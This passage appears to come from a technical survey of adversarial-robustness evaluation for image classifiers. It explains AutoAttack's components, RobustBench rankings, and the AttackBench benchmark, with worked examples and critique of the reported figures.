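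The paper defines the false-alarm rate once as a share of innocent queries and once as a share of flagged queries, so those figures need careful reading. The two Blacklight rows still show the trade-off, since the settings that removed the false alarms also missed nearly half of the attack queries.

Attackers can adapt to these detectors as well. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) re-evaluated four of them and found them all highly vulnerable to attacks tailored to the detector. Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstood one such attack.

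Detection combines well with random answers, because an attacker who averages the answers must send the same image repeatedly, which is the easiest pattern to recognise. Detection works less well against attacks that need few queries. The new detector took up to 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet. HopSkipJumpAttack sends 100 probes before its first step, but Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries against an undefended ResNet-50 at a bound of 0.05, so it would usually have succeeded before it was detected.

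## AutoAttack, which combines gradient attacks with random search

A defence that defeats one kind of attack often fails against another, so a tester needs several kinds, each with good settings. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that lower the margin.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in the 2020 paper *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, because most defence papers relied on PGD or a weaker attack. The best step size for PGD differs between networks, and a poor choice can make a network look more robust than it is. PGD also usually tries to maximize the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. Carlini and colleagues had published guidelines for testing defences a year earlier,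 but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could overestimate robustness.

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD (APGD) chooses its own step size, so the tester sets only the number of iterations, N. The first step size is 2ε. Under ℓ∞, a step that long takes every pixel to one end of its allowed range, whatever its current value. To keep the attack from jumping between corners of the ball, APGD adds momentum. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the next image is

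xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

APGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each interval after that is three percentage points shorter than the last, but never shorter than 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

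1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the loss rises slightly in three steps and falls back in the fourth, 75% of the steps succeed but the attack makes no progress. After halving the step size, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. At a bound of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels and can fall to a sixteenth of a level.

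The checkpoints scale with N, so a longer run explores for longer before it settles. In tests on four adversarially trained networks, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher, whereas PGD with a fixed step size levelled off early.

Croce and Hein also compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It reduced mean robust accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the strongest single PGD version. With the margin as the loss, APGD reduced it to 49.5%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Most of the networks where APGD did worse than PGD had gradient masking. On these, PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε and worked almost like random search.

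### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the class scores. The margin keeps a useful gradient when the scores are large, but its value still grows with them. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which HO-FMN also uses, removes the scale:

DLR(x) = − ( f(x, y) − max f(x, j) ) / ( f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎ )

The maximum is over all classes j ≠ y, and f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin. Adding a constant to every score cancels in both differences, and multiplying every score by a positive constant cancels in the ratio. Here are three sets of scores that give the same predictions, with the first class as the true one:

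| Class scores | Margin | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 1) | 1 | 0.327 | −0.25 |
| (15, 14, 11) | 1 | 0.327 | −0.25 |
| (5000, 4000, 1000) | 1000 | 0 | −0.25 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when the model is wrong. It needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to the two-input model.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss, which replaces the highest rival score with the score of a chosen class t. If the divisor stayed the same, the numerator and denominator would be equal when t was the third-highest class, and the loss would always be −1. The targeted version therefore divides by f₍₁₎ − (f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)/2. The loss still rises as the target class's score approaches the true class's score.

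The scale of a network's scores alone can hide most of its weakness to attacks. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy had 79.7% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 41.2% under APGD with targeted DLR. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before running PGD on the cross-entropy loss also exposed much of this weakness.

### FAB: following the boundary back towards the original

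Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, developed the third part, FAB. It is a minimum-norm attack for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ that linearises the boundary as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the image towards the original. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Linearise: at the current image, estimate the distance to the boundary of each rival class from the score gap and the dual norm of its gradient. Choose the nearest boundary and treat it as flat.
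2. Project: find the point on this flat boundary closest to the current image, and the point closest to the original. Both must have valid pixel values.
3. Mix: move to a weighted average of the two points, and slightly past the boundary.
4. Step back: if the model misclassifies the new image, save it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original.

The point computed from the original image gets a weight of d/(d + d₀), up to a fixed maximum, where d is the current image's distance to the flat approximation of the boundary and d₀ is the original image's distance to it. This weight is small when the current image is near the boundary, because the approximation is most accurate around the current image.

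Suppose FAB has reached δ = (−0.3, 0) in the two-input model, where the margin is 0.1. The closest boundary point to the current image is (−0.312, −0.016), at a distance of 0.02. DeepFool would go there and stop, with a perturbation of length 0.312. The closest boundary point to the original is (−0.12, −0.16), at a distance of 0.2. FAB gives this second point a weight of 0.02/0.22, or 0.09, and moves to (−0.295, −0.029), which has length 0.296. Ignoring the small overshoot, the next two iterations reach lengths of 0.268 and 0.248, and the length approaches the minimum of 0.2.

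After the last iteration, FAB uses three forward passes to search for a closer misclassified point on the line between its best result and the original input. FAB has no step size to tune, and Croce and Hein proved that shifting or rescaling the class scores does not change its result.

The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class, which takes too much computation on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore runs FAB against one target class at a time and uses only the boundary between that class and the true one.

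### The budget and the worst case per image

AutoAttack uses the same settings on every network. For APGD with DLR and for FAB, the nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Counting the passes that each attack needs per step gives these costs for an image that survives everything:

| Part | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
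| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 steps | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 × 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

The four attacks use up to about 9,700 passes per image, about half of them in Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks can therefore run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones did not break, so testing a weak network takes little time. Scionis and colleagues measured averages ranging from fewer than 200 passes per image, for networks with almost no robust accuracy, to 7,566 for a network with 77.1% robust accuracy.

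### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without randomness, taken from recent defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of those. The exception was a network whose designers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than theirs.

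Of AutoAttack's parts, APGD with targeted DLR gave the lowest robust accuracy on 33 networks, Square Attack on nine and FAB on five. Two parts tied at 0% on the remaining two networks. The table shows robust accuracy on six of the networks. The ℓ∞ bound is 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
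|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| New training loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
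| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, such as the one in the first row, targeted DLR alone came within a few tenths of a point of the full result. FAB, the minimum-norm attack, helped most on networks where cross-entropy failed badly. On the bilateral network, it lowered accuracy 2.4 points further than targeted DLR. The combined figure is lower still, so the two attacks evidently succeeded on partly different images.

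Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, was the strongest part on every MNIST network that kept any robust accuracy. It also beat the best gradient attack by 12 points on k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the network's output jump as the image changes, so that gradients are of little use to an attacker. FAB failed on every image against this defence. But Square Attack alone would have been a poor test for most CIFAR-10 networks.

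APGD with cross-entropy was never the strongest of AutoAttack's attacks on these 49 networks, but it was the strongest on defences that add randomness. Where the randomness mattered, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per APGD step and 20 queries per Square Attack trial, and ran Square Attack for only 1,000 trials. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change makes the network classify them correctly again.

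Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine randomised cases, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points. Six of the nine came from one defence whose randomness had little effect, so Croce and Hein ran the ordinary attacks on it, including FAB, without averaging. In one of these cases, robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the test for a public ranking of defences. The ranking uses one bound per dataset and norm: 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. To keep the results reliable, it admits only classifiers that meet three conditions:

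- Their gradients with respect to the image are not generally zero.
- They give the same answer every time for the same image.
- They do not run an optimisation while classifying.

AutoAttack gives stable results but is slow to run. On one CIFAR-10 network with 62.8% robust accuracy, the standard deviation across four random seeds was about 0.02 points, and each run took 11.8 hours on one GPU.

AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because such a drop suggests gradient masking. The k-winners-take-all network triggers this warning. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once cut the network's robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

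RobustBench lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each network next to AutoAttack's result, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ had 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The second-ranked network had a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.3%, but ranked lower because an attack designed for it had reduced its accuracy to 73.1%.

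That network is an existing robust network with an extra component, MeanSparse, that simplifies its internal features. Attackers got around MeanSparse by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For another add-on, a layer based on differential equations, they added examples made on the network without it. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking include four such cases, and all four have the same pattern:

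| Add-on and dataset | Base network, best known | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (first network) | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (second network) | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Differential-equation layer, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Each add-on raised the AutoAttack score, but the tailored attack showed that the network was slightly less robust with the add-on than without it. RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the differential-equation layer but not for MeanSparse, so its warning misses some of these cases.

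### Defences that need their own attack

Some defences exploit how attacks define success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with networks that have extra "dummy" classes. AutoAttack raises whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which is usually a dummy class. But the defender treats a dummy label as harmless, so the attack has not actually succeeded and the measured robust accuracy is too high. A better step size or loss scale does not help, because the attack still pushes the image towards a dummy class.

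*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, describes reliable evaluation as still contested. It cites work showing that even TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Another example is defences that clean the image with a diffusion model before classifying it, which look stronger than they are when tested with a single random cleaning run or with faulty gradients.

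Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, but it is still the usual reference. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it as the standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used robustness benchmark but criticises its lack of ordinary networks for comparison. The CIFAR-10 ranking has one, with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 ranking has none.

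### One bound, and cheaper replacements

At a single perturbation bound, AutoAttack can be too strong to show differences in robustness between weak networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image classifiers on many qualities and found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all classifiers trained without adversarial training. The paper used FGSM and PGD instead, which produce a wider range of scores but overstate robustness.

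The bound also affects how defences rank. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a range of bounds, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2. AutoAttack needs a new run for each bound, although FAB finds a perturbation size for every image it breaks.

Some researchers reduce computation by leaving out parts of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB because it is much less effective on the paper's networks, cuts the attack steps from 100 to 40 and tests on a quarter of the images. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports that FAB and Square Attack are much slower than APGD and rarely succeed where it fails, so it leaves them out when estimating margins but includes them when measuring robustness. Omitting these attacks is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it is riskier for a new kind of defence because they include those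 that exposed weaknesses in the bilateral and k-winners-take-all networks.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead improves the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the classes with the highest scores, but in a linear classifier the nearest boundary also depends on the slopes, so MALT uses both to order the classes. It ran five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. On the CIFAR-100 ranking, it gained only 0.01 and 0.06 points on two networks, so its main advantage there is speed.

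Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-norm attacks to measure robust accuracy at every perturbation bound, using a fixed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. AutoAttack at a single bound uses more passes than the 4,000-pass version only for networks with more than about 40% robust accuracy. The table compares AutoAttack with these combinations at AutoAttack's usual bounds, on 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had not used to choose the combinations.

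| Norm | Networks on which 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gain was on an ImageNet network under ℓ2, where robust accuracy was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the combination. AutoAttack is still slightly ahead under ℓ∞, the norm that most defences train for. Scionis and colleagues combine only gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that these would not reliably test defences that mask gradients or use steps without a derivative. They suggest adding black-box attacks, as AutoAttack does with Square Attack.

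## AttackBench, which compares attacks under one computing budget

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four parts themselves, and other attacks might do better in their place. The papers that introduce attacks are a poor guide, because most of them report that the new attack beats earlier ones. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, the Brendel-Bethge attack beats FMN under ℓ2 in its designers' measurements but does worse than FMN in those of Pintor and colleagues.

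Cinà and colleagues give three reasons for such conflicts. First, researchers test on different networks and use different measures, usually the success rate at one bound for fixed-budget attacks and the median perturbation size for minimum-norm attacks. Second, they allow attacks different amounts of computation. Third, they often run versions of older attacks that others rewrote for software libraries, without checking them against the original code.

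AttackBench, presented at AAAI in 2025, holds these things constant. It runs 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. After dropping some that did poorly there, it runs 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. Each implementation may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

### Networks, settings and the pass counter

Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one is undefended, one is trained for provable robustness, two are adversarially trained, and one uses k-winners-take-all, the defence that masks gradients by making the output discontinuous. The four ImageNet networks are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. The tests use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images.

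The implementations come from six public libraries and the attacks' own designers. All run with default settings except the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose usual search for the constant c would far exceed the limit.

AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts the passes for each image, which leaves the attack's own code unchanged. Once an image has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The limit allows 1,000 steps of DDN or FMN. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the run, because some implementations return only their last one.

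### The optimality score

The score compares an attack with a reference that takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation found by any of the tested attacks. Let ε₀ be the smallest bound at which the reference brings robust accuracy to zero. Let ρ be the network's clean accuracy and A the area under an attack's robust-accuracy curve from 0 to ε₀. The attack's optimality on that network is

(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A_ref)

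where A_ref is the reference's area. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. The area is simply the mean perturbation size over all images, with failures and sizes above ε₀ counted as ε₀.

The table applies this to the five-image example from the first section, now with two attacks. The network misclassifies the first image even without an attack, so ρ is 80%. The reference needs a bound of 0.5 to make the network misclassify every image, so ρ·ε₀ is 0.4.

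| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 94.7% |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 89.5% |
| Reference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 100% |

Both attacks have a median of 0.2. At a bound of 0.15, attack A has the higher success rate (40% against 20%), but at 0.25 attack B does (80% against 60%). Attack A has the better optimality score, which takes all bounds into account.

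The scale depends on the hardest image. If both attacks and the reference needed a perturbation of size 2 for image 5, ε₀ would be 2, and the scores would rise to 99.1% and 98.2% even though the results on the other images were the same. Small gaps between scores near 100% can therefore correspond to large differences on easy images.

AttackBench averages the scores over the networks of each dataset and ranks the attacks by that average, separately for each norm.

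### Searching for the bound from outside the attack

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD returns no smallest perturbation, so AttackBench runs it inside an outer search over ε. For each image, the search works as follows:

1. Run the attack at a starting bound, which is 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞.
2. Halve the bound after a success or double it after a failure, until there has been one of each.
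3. Use the remaining runs for a binary search between the two bounds.

The search has ten runs, so each gets about 200 passes, or 100 gradient steps. In the two-input model, where the smallest ℓ2 perturbation has length 0.2, the attack succeeds at bounds of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and fails at 0.125. The other six runs search between 0.125 and 0.25, and the smallest successful bound is 0.2012, which is 0.6% above the true minimum.

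The outer search works with any fixed-budget attack, but each run starts from scratch and has only a tenth of the passes. The search also relies on every run being correct. If the run at 0.219 had missed an existing adversarial example, the search would have continued between 0.219 and 0.25 and never returned to smaller bounds. DDN and FMN keep the direction they have found when the bound changes, and they can raise a bound that turns out to be too small.

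In AttackBench, attacks that adjust the perturbation bound themselves are not clearly better than attacks designed for a fixed bound. DDN leads under ℓ2, but Auto-PGD, a fixed-bound attack run with the outer search, leads under ℓ∞ on both datasets.

Scionis and colleagues have since moved the search inside Auto-PGD. Their version scales the step size with the bound, and at checkpoints it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far. When they built combinations of attacks with a budget of 4,000 passes per image, their selection procedure gave this version 3,200 passes under ℓ∞ and 2,900 under ℓ1. The pool did not include Auto-PGD with an outer search, so the result does not show which way of finding the bound is better.

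### The rankings

The table lists the top three attacks for each norm, with their optimality scores as percentages and their running times. "Targeted Auto-PGD" aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Dataset and norm | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4 (292 s) | FMN 85.3 (279 s) | VFGA 80.2 (106 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2 (280 s) | Auto-PGD 90.9 (892 s) | FMN 90.4 (276 s) |
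| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | DDN 92.9 (278 s) | Auto-PGD 92.9 (709 s) | Targeted Auto-PGD 92.2 (642 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6 (626 s) | Auto-PGD 97.5 (712 s) | BIM 94.6 (692 s) |
| ImageNet, ℓ0 | σ-zero 99.8 (345 s) | FMN 87.5 (359 s) | VFGA 71.2 (76 s) |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | Auto-PGD 98.0 (1,086 s) | PDPGD 97.3 (339 s) | Targeted Auto-PGD 94.8 (990 s) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | DDN 98.6 (336 s) | Targeted Auto-PGD 98.1 (325 s) | BIM 97.3 (1,252 s) |
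| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2 (359 s) | PDPGD 98.2 (409 s) | FMN 98.2 (335 s) |

The CIFAR-10 times match each attack's times on its slowest network. They are far too short for 10,000 images and probably cover one batch of 128.

DDN and Auto-PGD tie under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 because they are strong on different networks. DDN scored 88.7 to Auto-PGD's 81.1 on the network with provable robustness, but 83.2 to Auto-PGD's 92.8 on the k-winners-take-all network.

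Their times differ mostly because of the code. On the slowest network, the original Auto-PGD took 709 seconds, while the AdvLib library's version took 277 seconds, about as long as DDN. In an outer search, the images in a batch soon need different bounds, and Cinà and colleagues found that only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks accept a separate bound for each image. This probably explains why the other versions are slower. AdvLib's version scored slightly lower on average on CIFAR-10, at 90.8.

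VFGA is fast because it stops as soon as it succeeds, but even with no limit on perturbation size it succeeded on only 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 63.6% of ImageNet images.

An attack's rank can also depend on a single network. Under ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of FAB averaged 97.8 on four of the CIFAR-10 networks, close to targeted Auto-PGD's 98.3. On the fifth, a k-winners-take-all network, it scored 0.6 because FAB relies on a linear estimate of the boundary. That lowered its average over all five networks to 78.3, which put it outside the top five attacks.

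### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed entries

Under ℓ0, the attacker wants to change as few entries as possible, but the number of changed entries has no useful gradient. Making a nonzero change slightly smaller leaves the count the same. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive constant. Each term is close to 1 for a large change and falls to 0 as the change shrinks. With σ = 0.001, the perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) in the two-input model counts as 1.90 and (0, −0.25) as 0.98. Both reach the boundary, so the attack prefers the one that changes a single entry.

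Each step of σ-zero has four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the smooth count, plus the gradient of the margin if the model is still right.
2. Normalise the gradient and move δ against it.
3. Set every entry of δ that is smaller than a threshold to zero.
4. Raise the threshold if the model misclassifies the image, and lower it otherwise.

The threshold plays a similar role to the bound in DDN. A higher threshold removes more entries, leaving the attack fewer to fool the model with. FMN instead decides at each step how many entries may change and keeps the largest ones. On the undefended ImageNet network, σ-zero scored 99.6 and FMN 83.5.

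### PDPGD: a penalty that changes during the run

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), a 2021 attack by Matyasko and Chau, adds a misclassification term to the norm of the perturbation, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. The term's weight, λ, corresponds to Carlini and Wagner's constant c. PDPGD raises λ while the model classifies the input correctly and lowers it once the model is wrong, so it doesn't need repeated runs to find a good value. It updates the perturbation (the primal variable) and λ (the dual variable) together.

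Ordinary gradient steps work badly on the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms because these norms have corners or jumps. PDPGD therefore takes a gradient step on the misclassification term alone, then reduces the norm in a separate proximal step. Under ℓ1, the proximal step works like FMN's projection, except that the amount subtracted from every entry's absolute value depends on the step size instead of the bound.

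Suppose PDPGD starts at δ = 0 in the two-input model, with λ = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the margin is (3, 4), so the gradient step gives (−0.09, −0.12). Moving each entry toward zero by up to 0.1 then leaves (0, −0.02). The attack has changed only the input with the larger gradient, which is the best direction under ℓ1, and further steps continue in that direction.

PDPGD leads under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 mainly because of its results on the provably robust network, where it scored 91, compared with 83 for Auto-PGD and 75 for FMN. Under ℓ0 it scored only 39.3. Its standard ℓ0 step sets small entries to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Scionis and colleagues replaced this with a step that also shrinks the remaining entries, to make the perturbations sparser. Their 4,000-pass combination of attacks for ℓ0 uses 600 passes for the modified attack and 3,200 for σ-zero.

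### One attack in different libraries

Auto-PGD scored 90.9 under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with its designers' code and 26 with the version in ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. ART's version therefore uses up to five times as many passes at each bound and exhausts its budget after a few bounds, before the outer search reaches the small ones. The extra starts might have helped with a larger budget.

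Some libraries also need more computation for the same step. The Carlini-Wagner attack and FAB both use the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which can be computed in one backward pass. Some implementations use a separate backward pass for each score, so they complete fewer steps within the limit.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's version uses the difference-of-logits ratio. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since DDN also uses cross-entropy and scored 98.6 under ℓ2 on the same networks.

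Several implementations did not work at all in some cases. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes if any starting image is not misclassified, and the ℓ0 version of FMN in the library Foolbox crashes during its projection.

Foolbox's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack ranked last on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and second to last under ℓ2. On the undefended network under ℓ2, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and its success rate of 5.4% was almost exactly the network's ordinary error rate. It evidently never found a starting point for its search along the boundary, so its low rank is not evidence against the method. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, the method had performed about as well as FMN when both were tuned for each image.

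Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, recommend checking an attack's implementation carefully before using it to test a model. For example, a tester who used ART's Auto-PGD under ℓ1 would have greatly overestimated the robustness of all five CIFAR-10 networks.

### What the best attacks have in common

Cinà and colleagues list three features of the top-ranked attacks:

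- Nearly all of them normalise or project the gradient, so that its length does not determine the length of the step.
- Most of them reduce the step size during the run, either on a fixed schedule such as cosine decay or when progress stalls. No attack with a fixed step size came first under any norm.
- Only a few use Adam or momentum.

These are observations about the ranking, and Cinà and colleagues did not test the features one at a time. A fixed step size can also work well, since BIM uses one and came third under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and under ℓ2 on ImageNet. Floris and colleagues' tests on FMN are more direct evidence because they varied the parts of a single attack, and the loss mattered most.

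### How far to trust the scores

The reference is the best result among the tested attacks, so the true smallest perturbations may be smaller. In the five-image example, if a new attack found a perturbation of 0.05 for image 2, Attack A's score would fall from 94.7% to 90%, although its own results would be the same. The problem is greatest under ℓ0, where only six implementations were tested. σ-zero found the smallest perturbation for most images and so largely defines the reference. Its score of 98.4 means that the other attacks rarely beat it, but its perturbations may still be far from the true minimum.

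AttackBench includes no gradient-free attacks, which Cinà and colleagues leave to future work. This matters most for its k-winners-take-all network, because the gradient-free Square Attack was stronger than all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on another network with the same defence. The reference for AttackBench's network is therefore probably too large, and an attack with a high score there may still miss many nearby adversarial examples.

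The default settings make the comparison reproducible, but they favour attacks whose defaults suit these networks. Mura and colleagues made FMN stronger by tuning it for each network. AttackBench's creators also designed several of the attacks that did well in it. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio worked on σ-zero, Rony on DDN, and Pintor, Roli and Biggio on FMN. Rony and Ben Ayed also wrote AdvLib. AttackBench's creators published their code and the scores for each network, so others can check the results.

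Some published scores do not fit the definition. In the library TorchAttacks, Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, and its success rate equaled the network's own error rate. By the formula, its ℓ2 score should be 0, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 66.2. The leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so such errors should mainly affect the lower part of the ranking.

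The number of experiments is also inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 815, but it lists 510 for CIFAR-10 (102 implementations on five networks) and 140 for ImageNet (35 on four), which add up to 650. The difference of 165 equals the number of ℓ∞ experiments on CIFAR-10 (33 implementations on five networks), so the total may count those twice. The list of 20 attacks has 22 entries, but three are versions of Auto-PGD, and counting them as one attack gives 20. Neither discrepancy changes the scores.

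### New entries and combinations

Developers can add an attack to AttackBench without rerunning the earlier ones. They submit their attack's perturbation size for each image, and AttackBench updates the reference and recalculates every score. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, has since turned the benchmark into a Python package. The package includes SuperDeepFool, an attack missing from the 2025 ranking, but its documentation gives no score for that attack.

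No attack scored 100% in AttackBench, so each one missed smaller perturbations that others found. Scionis and colleagues argue that this makes individual rankings a poor way to choose several attacks to run together. They also object to giving every attack the same budget. Under ℓ1, their combinations run FMN from the original image for only 100 passes, because further steps rarely improved the combined result.

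They use the same area to rank defences. The reference is then an imaginary network whose distance to an adversarial example, for each image, is the largest among all the networks tested. A network's score is its area divided by the reference's. Among 20 CIFAR-10 networks, one adversarially trained under ℓ∞ ranked first under ℓ∞ with 87.7%, but 14th under ℓ1 with 25.5% and 16th under ℓ2 with 54.2%.
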